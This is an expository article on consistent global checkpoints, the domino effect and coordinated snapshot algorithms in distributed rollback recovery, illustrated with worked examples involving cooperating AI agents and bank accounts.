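# The domino effect and consistent global checkpoints in distributed rollback recovery

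## Processes, messages and checkpoints

Rollback recovery lets computer systems survive failures. A program saves copies of its state as it runs, and after a failure it resumes from a saved copy instead of starting again. This is fairly simple for a program working alone, but harder for programs that exchange messages to cooperate. When one of them returns to an earlier state, the others still hold messages it sent after that point, and may have done work that depends on them. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and it has recently reappeared in teams of AI agents.

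Two AI agents (roughly, programs in which a language model chooses the next action) share a purchasing job. The pricing agent collects quotes and sends the ordering agent a message that the cheapest supplier charges 40 dollars a unit. The ordering agent drafts a purchase order using that price. A human supervisor then notices that the pricing agent misread a currency and restores it from a copy saved before it looked at any quotes. The pricing agent starts over with no record of having sent a price. The system must now deal with the ordering agent, whose draft still relies on that price.

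If the supervisor leaves the receiving agent alone, that agent will place an order at a price that nobody supplied in the restored history. Returning it to a state from before the message arrived removes the price, along with everything else the agent has done since. If it had already passed its draft to a third agent, the supervisor faces the same choice with that agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives this conflict between a rewound agent and its peers as the reason self-repairing agent designs need versioning.

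### Processes and their order of events

Each of these programs is called a process. It has its own state and affects other processes only by sending messages. Its state is everything that its next step depends on, such as the values in its memory and its place in the program. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), the standard overview of the field, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues assume a fixed number *N* of processes that communicate only by messages. The definitions below do not cover other kinds of influence, such as two programs reading and writing the same file.

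A checkpoint is a saved copy of a process's state from which the process can restart. The process writes it to stable storage, which is storage whose contents survive every failure the system is designed to tolerate. Elnozahy and colleagues point out that the kind of storage needed depends on those failures, though people often assume it means a disk. If only one process can fail at a time, the memory of another process is enough. If machines crash and come back, a local disk is enough. If a machine may be lost permanently, the copy must be stored outside it, for example in a replicated file system.

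Working out what a rollback affects requires knowing which events could have influenced which others. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defined the relation that the field still uses for this, called "happened before". One event happened before another if both belong to the same process and occurred in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, regardless of when they occurred in physical time.

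In the example, sending the price happened before drafting the order. Anything the pricing agent did after sending the price, such as looking up a fourth supplier, is concurrent with the drafting, because no message carried information about it to the agent drafting the order. So when a rollback removes an event, it puts in doubt only the events that the removed event happened before.

Lamport's relation tracks possible influence, so the ordering agent's receipt of the price counts even though the agent might have ignored it. Johnson and Zwaenepoel (1990), in *Recovery in Distributed Systems Using Optimistic Message Logging and Checkpointing*, justify this conservative approach. Any part of a sender's state may be included in a message, so the state of a process that receives the message depends on the state from which the sender sent it. A recovery system that cannot read the messages has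 no way to track influence more precisely.

### Which combinations of states are possible

A global state consists of one state for each process. Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), start from the fact that processes without a common clock cannot all record their states at the same instant. A set of saved states therefore combines states from different moments, and we need to determine which combinations make sense.

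Suppose the pricing agent's state was saved just after it sent the price, and the ordering agent's state was saved just before the price arrived. The price is then an in-transit message, recorded as sent but not yet as received. This is normal, because every message takes time to arrive, so every real run passes through such states.

If the pricing agent's saved state dates from before it sent the price, and the ordering agent's dates from after the price arrived, then the ordering agent has a message that the pricing agent has not yet sent. This combination of states cannot occur in a real run, whatever the speed of the network or the machines. The price is then an orphan message, which is a message recorded as received but not as sent. The supervisor created this same situation.

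A consistent global state, also called a consistent cut, is a set of states, one per process, in which every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. For a connection that delivers messages in order, let *n* be the number of messages recorded as sent along it in the sender's state and *m* the number recorded as received in the receiver's state. Chandy and Lamport require *n* ≥ *m*. If seven messages are recorded as sent and five as received, two are in transit, which is allowed. If seven are recorded as sent and eight as received, the eighth is an orphan. If the condition fails in either direction on any connection, the whole global state is impossible.

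An in-transit message does not make a checkpoint inconsistent, but the system may still have to deliver it after a restart. Chandy and Lamport give the example of two processes that pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records the connection while it is empty, then records the sending process after the token has left it, the combined record contains no token. A system restored from that record would have lost the token permanently. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, if the programs rely on the network to deliver every message, the recovery system must save in-transit messages and deliver them after a restart. Programs that already cope with dropped messages can handle a message lost in recovery the same way.

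The restored state also need not be one that the system was ever in. Suppose the pricing agent and the ordering agent received unrelated notes, the first at 10:00 and the second at 10:05. Now combine the pricing agent's state before its note with the ordering agent's state after its own. The system was never in this combined state. But the two receipts are concurrent, so a slightly slower connection to the pricing agent would have produced it, and neither agent could have detected the difference. Johnson and Zwaenepoel call a state consistent if an outside observer could have seen it at some instant, regardless of the relative speeds of the processes. Elnozahy and colleagues require only that recovery restore a state that could have occurred in a correct run without failures and that agrees with what the system has already shown to the outside world.

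### The recovery line

After a failure, the only states available are those the processes saved. Elnozahy and colleagues, in a draft of their survey, define a consistent global checkpoint as a set of *N* checkpoints, one from each process, that forms a consistent global state. The system can restart from any such set, but it loses the least work by restarting from the most recent one, called the recovery line.

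Suppose the pricing agent saved checkpoints at 9:00 and 10:15, the ordering agent saved checkpoints at 9:30 and 10:30, and the price passed from the pricing agent to the ordering agent at 10:00. The times are only illustrative, and the agents need not share a clock. Taking one checkpoint from each agent gives four combinations.

| Pricing agent restarts from | Ordering agent restarts from | State of the price message | Consistent? |
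|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 9:30 | neither sent nor received | yes |
| 9:00 | 10:30 | received, never sent | no |
| 10:15 | 9:30 | sent, in transit | yes |
| 10:15 | 10:30 | sent and received | yes |

If the power fails at 11:00, the bottom row is the recovery line and each agent loses less than an hour. But suppose the pricing agent misread the currency at 9:50 and the supervisor finds out at 11:00. The 10:15 checkpoint already contains the mistake, so the pricing agent must go back to 9:00. Only the top row is then left, so the ordering agent can't use its 10:30 checkpoint and loses an hour and a half, although it made no mistake.

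An orphan process is one whose state depends on something that another process's rollback or failure has removed. Rolling it back can orphan further processes. In bad cases the rollbacks spread until every process restarts from the beginning, which is the domino effect that Brian Randell described in 1975.

There is always a single most recent consistent set of checkpoints, even if one consistent set is later for the pricing agent and another is later for the ordering agent. Take any two consistent sets and form a new set by choosing, for each process, the later of its two checkpoints. Any message recorded as received in the new set was recorded as received in one of the old sets. That old set is consistent, so it also recorded the message as sent. The sender's checkpoint in the new set is at least as late, so it records the sending too. The new set is therefore consistent, and it is at least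 as late as both old sets for every process. Johnson and Zwaenepoel proved the corresponding result for systems that also log their messages.

### The outside world

Unlike the processes described so far, some recipients of messages cannot roll back. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has dispensed. The outside world consists of all such recipients, including a bank or a person who has read an email. They model it as one special process that exchanges messages with the others, never fails and never rolls back.

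If the ordering agent had emailed its purchase order to the supplier before the supervisor stepped in, the supplier would hold a message that no rollback could remove. Every consistent global state would then have to show the email as sent, which would rule out all the ordering agent's checkpoints from before the email, including the only one without the wrong price. The usual defence, known as output commit, is to withhold output until the state that produced it is guaranteed to be recoverable. This protects against crashes but would not have helped here, because the state that produced the email was recoverable and contained the wrong price.

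A sender outside the system, such as a supplier providing a quote, may not resend a message that a process loses. A common approach is therefore to save each input on stable storage before the program uses it.

### What an AI agent's state consists of

In a language-model agent, the model is only one part of the program, and engineers call the part around it a harness. In the loop described in *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the harness calls the model with a context made up of instructions, earlier actions and tool results, reads the output, runs whatever tool the output calls for (a command, a search, a request to some service), and adds the result to the context for the next call. The harness assembles the context each time, so the model can take into account only what the harness puts there.

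The conversation is therefore the core of the agent's state, but the state includes much more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the progress of each subtask, the current plan, facts the agent has established (such as the user's time zone), long-term memory that lasts across sessions, and pending tool calls, which are calls the agent has issued that have not yet returned. Guo and colleagues add what they call the environment state, which includes the files and running programs on the agent's machine and the data it has changed in remote services.

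In the terms used above, a pending tool call is an exchange in transit. A restored agent may wait for an answer that will not be delivered again, or it may issue the call a second time. A remote service counts as another process if it can return to an earlier state along with the agent, and as part of the outside world if it cannot. Guo and colleagues observe that rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update. In their example, an agent cleans up records in a remote database and writes a report of its changes to a local file. Reverting only the file leaves the report inconsistent with the database.

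Conversely, if someone restores the files but keeps the conversation, the conversation describes work whose results no longer exist. So a single agent's state can be inconsistent even when no other agent is involved. A checkpoint that treats the agent as one process has to save all these parts as of the same point in its run, but agent tools have tended to save only some of them.

### Stopped processes and wrong ones

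The power cut and the misread currency are different kinds of failure, and they led to different recovery lines. Most of the classical theory deals with failures like the power cut and assumes the fail-stop model, for which Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) gives three conditions. A failing processor halts before any erroneous change in its state can become visible to the others, the others can detect that it has halted, and they can still read part of its storage. Schneider wrote that most protocols of the time assumed processors like these or something equivalent, but that most real processors were not even good approximations of them. Schneider's design for approximating them uses *k* + 1 processors to run the same program and 2*k* + 1 others to each keep a copy of the storage, which lets it withstand *k* failures. The whole group halts as soon as the copies of the program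 try to write different things.

A process that fails by behaving wrongly, instead of stopping, keeps sending messages. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, studied the worst version of this failure, in which faulty components send conflicting information to different parts of the system. It showed that with unsigned messages, the correct components can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. The survey by Elnozahy and colleagues excludes such failures, and the methods it describes are not guaranteed to handle them.

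The definition of consistency does not depend on why a process rolled back, so it still applies when processes can make errors as well as stop. Choosing the checkpoints is harder, however. A process that stops sends nothing between its failure and the discovery of that failure, but a faulty process may send many messages, and every checkpoint taken after the error contains the error. Deleting old checkpoints is also riskier. Systems commonly delete checkpoints older than the recovery line, which is safe if processes only ever stop, but when an error is discovered late, those checkpoints may be the only ones without it.

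Language-model agents do crash, but confident mistakes are a more awkward kind of failure. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes experiments that planted a single false statement in teams of agents with fixed workflows, across several common frameworks. The statement could spread until the whole team treated it as settled, and it grew harder to correct the longer it stayed in the agents' contexts. An undisguised falsehood hardly spread in most settings, and the damage rose sharply only when the researchers hid its purpose and phrased it to suit the role of the agent that supplied it. Because the falsehoods were planted, the experiments don't show how often agents' own honest errors spread this way. Detecting the falsehood did not reliably contain it unless the system also rolled agents back or isolated them.

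## 1975 to 1980: recovery blocks and the discovery of the domino effect

The domino effect came out of research on programs that do the wrong thing. Brian Randell, a computer scientist at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, presented *System structure for software fault tolerance* (Randell, 1975) at a conference in Los Angeles. The paper proposed ways for a system to keep working despite mistakes in its own design. Randell was concerned with errors left in system software more than with occasional hardware malfunctions.

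Engineers already protected hardware with spare parts of the same design, which took over when a component wore out. A second copy of a faulty program cannot serve as a spare because it contains the same fault. The damage from a software design error is also harder to foresee, as Melliar-Smith explained to NASA in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (1983). A broken component usually affects only itself and a few neighbours, and engineers can sometimes list all the possible consequences. Nobody can make such a list for a design error, so the safe assumption is that the affected program may do anything, including produce plausible but slightly wrong results.

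### The recovery block

Randell's answer was the recovery block, which he had first described with Horning, Lauer and Melliar-Smith in 1974. On entering the block, a program saves its state. It then runs its primary version and applies an acceptance test, a yes-or-no check on the results. If the results pass, the program moves on. If they fail, or if an error shows up earlier, the program restores the saved state and runs an alternate, a different program for the same job. If every alternate fails, the block fails, and any enclosing block restores its own, earlier state and tries an alternate there.

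Randell, Lee and Treleaven, in *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (1978), give the example of a program that updates some data. The acceptance test checks whether the data is still valid. The primary version is a fast update, the first alternate is a slow but reliable one, and the last alternate only prints a warning that the update did not happen. The program does not try to diagnose the fault. It logs the error for people to look at later, and the next time it enters the block it tries the fast version first again, since different input may not trigger the fault.

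Recovery blocks depend heavily on the acceptance test. Randell and his co-authors point out that a stock-control program cannot detect when someone types in a valid but wrong quantity. Shrivastava and Akinpelu note in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks* that the test can demand no more than the weakest alternate delivers. In the update example the last alternate changes nothing, so the test can't require that the update took place. They suggest putting a second, stricter test inside the primary version. Melliar-Smith worried most about independence between the alternates and the test, since alternates that share a mistake, with each other or with the test, will fail together.

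### The two-process example

A recovery block restores the state of one program. If that program has sent messages since it saved its state, the recipients keep them.

In a simple example, two processes, P and Q, save checkpoints independently. P saves at minutes 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and Q saves at minutes 0, 15, 25, 35 and 45. P sends messages to Q at minutes 12, 22, 32 and 42, and Q sends messages to P at minutes 7, 17, 27 and 37. Each message takes a minute to arrive. At minute 48, P fails.

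P restarts from its latest checkpoint, taken at minute 40. In that state P has not yet sent its message of minute 42, but Q received that message at 43. The message is now an orphan in both Q's current state and Q's checkpoint at 45, so Q has to go back to 35. At 35, Q has not yet sent its message of minute 37, but P's checkpoint at 40 records the arrival of that message. P therefore has to go back to 30, and the same thing happens again and again.

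| Process | Goes back to | Message it has now not sent | Checkpoint that records its arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 42 | Q's at 45 |
| Q | 35 | 37 | P's at 40 |
| P | 30 | 32 | Q's at 35 |
| Q | 25 | 27 | P's at 30 |
| P | 20 | 22 | Q's at 25 |
| Q | 15 | 17 | P's at 20 |
| P | 10 | 12 | Q's at 15 |
| Q | 0 | 7 | P's at 10 |
| P | 0 | none | none |

Each process loses 48 minutes of work, and the eight checkpoints they saved along the way are useless.

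If Q had failed at 48 instead, it would have restarted from 45 and lost three minutes. P would have lost nothing, because Q sent no messages after 45. Randell and colleagues illustrate the domino effect with three processes, where the extent of the rollback also depends on which process fails. The first can return to its latest saved state without disturbing the others. If the second returns to its latest saved state, the first must go back two saved states. If the third has to go back, all three return to the start.

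### What makes it possible

The timing of the checkpoints matters more than their number. In the example, every checkpoint after minute 0 falls after its process has received a message and before it sends the next one. Saving more of P's states between minutes 38 and 42 would not have helped, because each would record Q's message of minute 37 but not P's message of minute 42. If P had saved its last checkpoint at minute 43 instead of 40, P would have lost five minutes of work and Q would have lost none. But designers cannot usually predict when processes will interact, and Shin and Lee (1984) concluded in *Evaluation of Error Recovery Blocks Used for Cooperating Processes* that placing checkpoints carefully cannot by itself rule out the domino effect.

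The domino effect also requires messages to flow in both directions, or around a longer loop. If only P had sent messages, Q would have rolled back to 35 and no further rollback would have been needed.

Finally, the recipients have to treat messages from the abandoned work as suspect. In his 2004 talk *Facing Up to Faults*, Randell noted that whether a domino effect can occur depends critically on what designers assume about validation, the checking of inputs and outputs. Some database systems of the 1970s restored an old state and then reprocessed the users' logged requests, so the users did not have to go back. This works only if the requests did not cause the error and did not rest on wrong answers from the system. Some messages also matter too little to force a rollback. Randell and colleagues mention a process that only monitors another's progress and can accept any of a range of values,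 even if the sender later retracts the one it sent.

Their definition of a recovery line is stricter than the current one because it forbids two processes from exchanging any information between one's checkpoint and the other's. This excludes in-transit messages as well as orphans, so it rejects some sets of checkpoints that a system able to redeliver messages could use. The domino effect occurs in their example under either definition, since every step involves an orphan. They call processes with no recovery line left "out of control".

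### How far back the rollbacks reach

Shin and Lee estimated how often recovery lines form by chance when processes save independently. In their model, each process saves and each pair of processes interacts at random moments, at fixed average rates. The model counts a new recovery line when a process saves and every other process has also saved since its last interaction. The time between consecutive recovery lines is an upper limit on how far a failure can roll the processes back.

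They simulated three processes, each saving its state once per unit of time on average, with each pair interacting equally often. The mean gap was about 2.6 units, during which the processes saved 7.5 states in total. When the processes saved at unequal rates (1.5, 1 and 0.5 per unit, the same total), the gap rose to about 3.4 units and the number of saved states to 9.7. Shifting the interactions from one pair to another made little difference.

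The mean gap grows sharply with the number of processes. With all the rates set to one per unit of time, their equations give a mean gap of 1 unit for two processes, 2.5 for three, 10.5 for four and 63 for five. The gap grows partly because a process with more partners receives more messages between saves.

However, the model overestimates the gaps between recovery lines for three or more processes, and it is hard to say by how much. Suppose A and B save their states and then exchange a message, and C saves later, having exchanged nothing with either since they saved. Those three checkpoints form a recovery line by Shin and Lee's definition, but the model does not count it because the last actions of A and B were interactions. Shin and Lee also chose random timing to make the mathematics tractable, and real programs may communicate in more regular patterns. I trust the finding that rollbacks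 get longer with more processes much more than the figure of 63.

### Conversations

In 1975, Randell proposed the conversation as a way to plan recovery lines in advance. Randell and Xu (2025) recall in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* that the danger of the domino effect motivated the idea. Each process in a group saves its state when it enters a conversation. Until the conversation ends, the members exchange messages only with one another. Each member applies its own acceptance test at the end, and none may leave until all have passed. If any member fails, all return to their entry states and try their alternates.

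Suppose P and Q hold conversations from 0 to 15, from 15 to 30 and from 30 to 45, and start another at 45. Each of their eight messages is then sent and received within a single conversation. When P fails at 48, each process now loses three minutes of work, although each has saved four states instead of five.

Conversations can also nest, so two members of a large conversation can hold a smaller one, and an error found there rolls back only those two. The ban on communicating with outside processes must be strict, because one stray message can make the newer recovery lines unusable. If a member must deal with a party that cannot roll back, Randell and colleagues use compensation, in which the member sends further information to correct what it sent earlier.

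The main drawback is that a process ready to leave must sit idle until the slowest member is ready too. Shin and Lee calculated the loss by adding up these waits. If *n* processes each take an exponentially distributed time to reach their tests, with the same mean, the slowest takes on average 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*n* times that mean. Two processes then lose one mean interval of work between them at each synchronisation, three lose 2.5 and ten lose about 19. Randell and colleagues still thought planned recovery lines were much better where designers could accept the delays. Conversations also cover only processes that cooperate on a task. The Newcastle group later developed Coordinated Atomic Actions for cases where processes also compete for the same resources.

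### Attempts to loosen the rules

*State Restoration in Systems of Communicating Processes* (Russell, 1980) defined three operations for processes that communicate through lists of messages. MARK saves a point in a program's execution, RESTORE returns the system to it, and PURGE discards information that recovery no longer needs. *Recovery Blocks for Communicating Systems* (Velardi and Ciciani, 1983) describes how Russell's scheme keeps a history of the messages each process has received. A process that rolls back can reread its messages from this history, so the senders don't have to roll back and resend them. The history doesn't help P and Q, because their problem is messages that the restored sender has not yet sent. Russell also showed that a system avoids the domino effect if, after each save, every process receives all its messages before it sends any. Later work enforced this rule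 with extra checkpoints.

K. H. Kim kept the conversation but devised more flexible ways to run it. According to Velardi and Ciciani, these increased traffic, because members had to send each other messages to keep track of which of them might force others to roll back. Velardi and Ciciani proposed a scheme that does not need a group. The operating system tests each message before sending it, and the sender saves a new state once the message passes. If the tests are reliable, no error leaves a process and no other process has to roll back. They admitted that reliable testing is a very strict requirement, and that testing every message could add too much overhead when a process sends many in a row. In that case they would test only once, at the last message. Errors could then escape, but the system would still avoid the domino effect as long as the process received nothing in the middle of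 the run.

Shin and Lee tried a compromise that lets processes run at their own pace. Whenever one process passes its test and saves its state, it asks all the others to save theirs, without a test, as soon as they finish their current instruction. If that process later finds an error it caused itself, all the processes return to this matching set of states, much as in the coordinated checkpoints that later became the usual solution. But if the error came from another process, the untested states may already contain it. The processes then have to keep rolling back until each one involved has gone back past at least one of its own tested checkpoints. With ten processes, each tested checkpoint requires nine untested ones, which Shin and Lee considered wasteful for processes that save often and rarely communicate.

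## 1978 to 1987: consistent cuts and coordinated snapshots

Conversations required programmers to plan recovery lines in advance, while independent checkpointing left them to chance. In the early 1980s, researchers began to have the system that runs the programs save a consistent set of checkpoints during normal execution, so that it would not have to search old checkpoints for one after a failure. Each process then only has to return to its latest checkpoint.

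Koo and Toueg, in *Checkpointing and Rollback-Recovery for Distributed Systems* (1986), gave two reasons for coordinating checkpoints. The domino effect causes delays that are unacceptable in a real-time system, such as one controlling an industrial process. Processes that save independently also need a lot of storage because they have to keep many old checkpoints. Tamir and Séquin, in *Error Recovery in Multicomputers Using Global Checkpoints* (1984), credit Barigazzi and Strigini with a 1983 proposal to save the states of all interacting processes together. This prevents the domino effect, so one generation of checkpoints is enough.

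The simplest ways to save a consistent set of checkpoints don't work well. If every process saved its state after each message it sent, the latest checkpoints would always be consistent, because any message recorded as received would also be recorded as sent. But this adds a lot of overhead, and Koo and Toueg point out that saving after every second message brings the domino effect back. Saving at an agreed time, such as on the hour, fails unless the clocks agree perfectly. If P's clock is two seconds fast, P can save and then send a message that reaches Q before Q saves.

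Mattern (1993), in *Efficient Algorithms for Distributed Snapshots and Global Virtual Time Approximation*, restates the consistency condition using Lamport's happened-before relation. A cut is consistent if, for every event it includes, it also includes every event that happened before that one.

### The marker algorithm

Chandy and Lamport found a way to record a consistent cut without using clocks or stopping the system. Lamport recalls that Chandy posed the problem over dinner in Austin, and that by the next morning each had found the same solution.

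Chandy and Lamport mainly wanted to detect conditions that, once true, stay true, such as all the processes having finished or some being deadlocked, each waiting for another. They mention checkpointing as a further use.

The algorithm assumes a fixed set of processes connected by one-way channels, so two processes that exchange messages have a channel in each direction. Every channel delivers every message intact, in the order sent, after some finite delay. There must also be a path of channels to every process from one that starts the snapshot. The processes send each other one extra kind of message, the marker, which has no effect on the programs' own work. Chandy and Lamport give rules for sending and receiving markers that amount to the following:

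1. To start a snapshot, a process records its own state. Any process may do this, and several may do it at once.
2. After recording its state, a process sends one marker along each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else along that channel.
3. If a marker arrives at a process that has not yet recorded its state, the process records it before receiving anything more along that channel. It records the channel as empty, and then follows rule 2.
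4. If a marker arrives at a process that has already recorded its state, the process records the contents of that channel. These are the messages that arrived along it after the process recorded its state and before the marker.

A process has finished its part when it has received a marker on every incoming channel. It can then send what it recorded to the process assembling the snapshot.

The rules prevent orphan messages because any message sent after the sender recorded its state travels behind a marker. The marker arrives first and makes the receiver record its state if it hasn't already, so the receiver's recorded state can't include that message. Stream-processing systems adopted a version of this idea in the 2010s, with markers called barriers.

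### Two bank accounts

Suppose processes A and B each hold an account with a balance of 100. B sends 20 to A, and A starts a snapshot before the money arrives.

| Event | A's balance | B's balance | What the snapshot records |
|---|---|---|---|
| B sends 20 to A | 100 | 80 | nothing yet |
| A starts the snapshot and sends a marker to B | 100 | 80 | A has 100 |
| A's marker reaches B, which sends its own marker to A | 100 | 80 | B has 80, nothing in transit from A to B |
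| The 20 reaches A | 120 | 80 | A notes the 20 as a late arrival |
| B's marker reaches A | 120 | 80 | 20 in transit from B to A |

The snapshot contains 100 + 80 + 20 = 200, the correct total. A system restarting from it would restore the two balances and deliver the 20 to A again. If the snapshot had left out the channel, the restored total would have been 180.

The opposite mistake would count the 20 twice. If B recorded 100 before sending the 20 and A recorded 120 after receiving it, the total would be 220. The rules prevent this because B would have sent its marker ahead of the 20, and A would have recorded 100 when the marker arrived.

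### Why a state that never occurred will do

Now suppose that A records 100, sends its marker and pays 10 to B. B then pays 20 to A before the marker arrives. The snapshot again records 100 for A, 80 for B and 20 in transit. But A's balance was already 90 when B's fell to 80, so the system was never in the recorded state.

The state recorded by a snapshot may never have occurred in the actual run. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could still have reached it from its state when the snapshot began, and could have gone from it to its state when the snapshot ended. The proof reorders the events of the actual run into another possible run that passes through the recorded state.

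Edsger Dijkstra heard about the algorithm from Chandy in July 1983 and wrote a version of the proof that uses colours. In his note, *The Distributed Snapshot of K. M. Chandy and L. Lamport* (1983), each process is white until it records its state and red afterwards. Each action and message has the colour of the process that performs or sends it at the time. The markers ensure that no white action receives a red message.

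Suppose a red action comes immediately before a white one in the actual run. The two must belong to different processes, since a process never turns from red back to white. The white action can't receive a message the red action sent, because that message would be red. So neither affects the other, and swapping them gives another possible run that ends in the same state. Each swap leaves one fewer pair in which a red action comes before a white one, so after a finite number of swaps, all the white actions come first.

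At the point where the white actions end and the red ones begin, every process is in the state it recorded. The messages then in transit are those sent in white actions and received in red ones, and these are also the recorded messages. In the bank example, A's payment of 10 is red and B's payment of 20 is white. With B's payment moved ahead of A's, the system passes through the recorded state.

Lai and Yang (1987), in *On Distributed Snapshots*, found a shorter proof. They postpone every red action by the duration of the whole snapshot, so there is a moment when every white action has happened and no red one has. No message arrives before it is sent, because no white action depends on a red one. Dijkstra's note adds that this condition is also necessary. If a white action received a red message, the sender must have turned red before the receiver, and no change in the processes' speeds could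 make them turn red at the same moment.

The result makes snapshots useful for detecting deadlock. If the recorded state shows a deadlock, the system is deadlocked by the time the snapshot ends. If it shows none, there was none when the snapshot began, although one may have formed since.

For recovery, the result guarantees that the restored state is a possible one, but not that the system will continue from there as it did before. A restarted process may receive messages in a different order, and A might never pay the 10.

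### Channels that reorder messages

The algorithm fails if a message can overtake a marker. Suppose B records 100, sends its marker and then pays 20 to A, and the 20 arrives before the marker. A's balance rises to 120, and A records 120 when the marker arrives. The recorded total is then 220 instead of 200.

Lai and Yang's method replaces markers with one bit on each message that gives the message's colour. A white process records its state before it receives a red message. In the example, the 20 arrives marked red, so A records 100 before accepting it. A process that receives no red messages might never record its state, so each process must eventually do so on its own initiative, or the process that starts the snapshot must send a signal to the others.

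Without a marker, A can't tell when the last white message has arrived. Lai and Yang have every process record all the messages it has sent and received on each channel, and the process that assembles the snapshot subtracts the received messages from the sent ones. These records can take a lot of storage. Lai and Yang showed that message counts are enough for detecting deadlock, but a recovery system that has to deliver the messages again needs their contents.

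Mattern proposed a more efficient way. The messages in transit are exactly the white messages that red processes receive, so whenever a red process receives a white message, it sends a copy to the process assembling the snapshot. Each process also reports the number of messages it had sent minus the number it had received when it recorded its state. The sum of these differences is the number of copies to expect. In the first bank example, B reports 1 and A reports 0, so the assembling process waits for one copy.

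According to Mattern, Taylor showed that any snapshot method for such channels must either attach information to the programs' messages or sometimes delay the programs. A method by Hélary uses delays. After a process records its state, it sends nothing more to a neighbour until it learns that the neighbour has recorded its state too.

### Stopping the whole machine

Tamir and Séquin proposed delaying all normal computation while the system took a checkpoint. They were designing for large parallel computers that would run long, non-interactive jobs such as weather forecasts and circuit simulations. They adapted two-phase commit, a database protocol in which all the participants first prepare a change and a coordinator then tells them to make it final.

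In the first phase, the coordinator stops its work and sends a request to its neighbours, which also stop and pass the request on. Each processor waits until a request has arrived from every neighbour. No neighbour sends ordinary messages after its request, so the links are then empty, and any messages that arrived during the wait become part of the receiver's saved state. Each processor then sends its state to disk. Once every state is confirmed to be on disk, the second phase begins. The coordinator tells the processors to resume, and the new checkpoint replaces the old one. If a processor fails before the replacement, the machine goes back to the old checkpoint.

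Before saving, neighbours also compare check codes for everything that has passed between them since the last checkpoint. The machine keeps only one completed checkpoint, so if it saved a corrupted state, it would have no earlier one to restore. The design also assumes that processors detect their own hardware faults. Neither the check codes nor this fault detection protects against errors in the program itself, which were Randell's original concern.

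For a machine of 1,000 processors, each with 256 kilobytes of state, Tamir and Séquin estimated that a checkpoint would take less than 19 seconds. Two checkpoints an hour would use about 1.1% of the machine's time. With a failure every ten hours, the total overhead, including lost work, would be 3.7%. These were rough estimates for a machine whose design was unfinished. Measurements on real systems followed in the 1990s.

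Chandy and Lamport's algorithm avoids the pause because processes keep working while the markers spread. A system that uses it for checkpoints still needs something like the second phase, because it can't delete the old checkpoints until every new one is on stable storage. Suppose P overwrites its only checkpoint with one that records receiving a message from Q, and Q crashes before saving its own. Q restarts from a state in which it hasn't sent the message, and P no longer has a checkpoint from before the message arrived. Koo and Toueg proved that, unless processes save after every send, any method that survives failures during checkpointing must be able to store at least two checkpoints per process.

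Loosely synchronized clocks can also replace the coordinator's requests. In a variant that Elnozahy and colleagues describe, each process saves a checkpoint at the appointed time, then waits for the largest possible difference between the clocks plus the maximum time needed to detect a failure. If no failure has been detected by then, all the others have saved theirs. During the wait, the processes must still hold back their messages or attach a checkpoint number to them.

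### Asking only the processes involved

These methods all involve every process, even those that have not communicated with the others since the last checkpoint. Koo and Toueg's method leaves out the processes that don't need to save a checkpoint.

Suppose Q wants to save its state. It takes a tentative checkpoint, which it can still discard, and sends a request to each process from which it has received a message since its last checkpoint. A process P that gets the request has to take a checkpoint only if Q's new checkpoint records the receipt of a message that P's latest checkpoint doesn't record as sent. So that P can check this, each process numbers its messages in increasing order, and Q's request includes the number of the last message it received from P. If that number is at least as high as the number of the first message P has sent Q since P's last checkpoint, P takes a tentative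 checkpoint and sends out requests of its own.

The replies travel back to Q. If every process has agreed, Q tells them all to make their checkpoints permanent. If any process has refused or failed, they all discard their tentative checkpoints. Between taking a tentative checkpoint and learning the decision, a process may receive ordinary messages but not send any. If it sent one, the message could reach a process that had not yet taken its own tentative checkpoint, and become an orphan.

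Suppose A has received a message from B, B has received one from C, and D has received messages from A but sent none. In Koo and Toueg's method, a checkpoint started by A involves B and C but not D. They proved that if any process involved kept its old checkpoint, the set of checkpoints would be inconsistent.

D's old checkpoint may not record receiving a message that A's new checkpoint records as sent. Koo and Toueg suggest letting network protocols that resend lost messages redeliver such in-transit messages. They also mention changing the method so that no messages are in transit at a checkpoint, but then more processes have to save checkpoints.

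Processes must also coordinate their restarts, even from consistent checkpoints. Suppose Q receives a message from P and sends a reply, but P fails before the reply arrives. P returns to its checkpoint, tells Q to do the same and immediately resumes, sending Q a new message. Then Q's old reply arrives. Q's rollback erases its record of sending that reply, so the reply becomes an orphan and P must roll back again. P's second rollback erases its record of sending the new message, which Q may have received by now, so Q must roll back again. If each process keeps sending as soon as it restarts, the rollbacks can continue forever without another failure. Koo and Toueg call this problem livelock.

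They prevent it by having the processes agree to roll back before any of them resumes, again in two phases. A process has to take part only if it has received a message that the rollback "unsends". In Tamir and Séquin's design, by contrast, every failure rolls back the whole machine.

In the two-process example with independent checkpoints, P and Q each lost 48 minutes of work when P failed at minute 48. If both had saved at minute 40, when no message was in transit, each would have lost 8 minutes. With markers, P would have saved at minute 40 and sent a marker that reached Q at minute 41, ahead of P's message of minute 42. Q would have saved when the marker arrived and lost 7 minutes. With coordinated checkpoints, processes lose at most the work done since the last completed checkpoint, however many messages they have exchanged.

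Independent checkpoints still do better in some cases. If Q is the one that fails at minute 48, it loses only 3 minutes of work with independent checkpoints, against 8 with a coordinated checkpoint at minute 40. Under Koo and Toueg's rules, P would lose nothing either way, because Q sent no messages after minute 40. The system would only have to deliver P's message from minute 42 again.

### The wait before output

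The main drawback of coordinated checkpoints is slow output commit. A restored system may continue differently, so it may not repeat a payment that A made after the last checkpoint. A therefore can't release cash until a new global checkpoint includes the state in which A authorised the payment.

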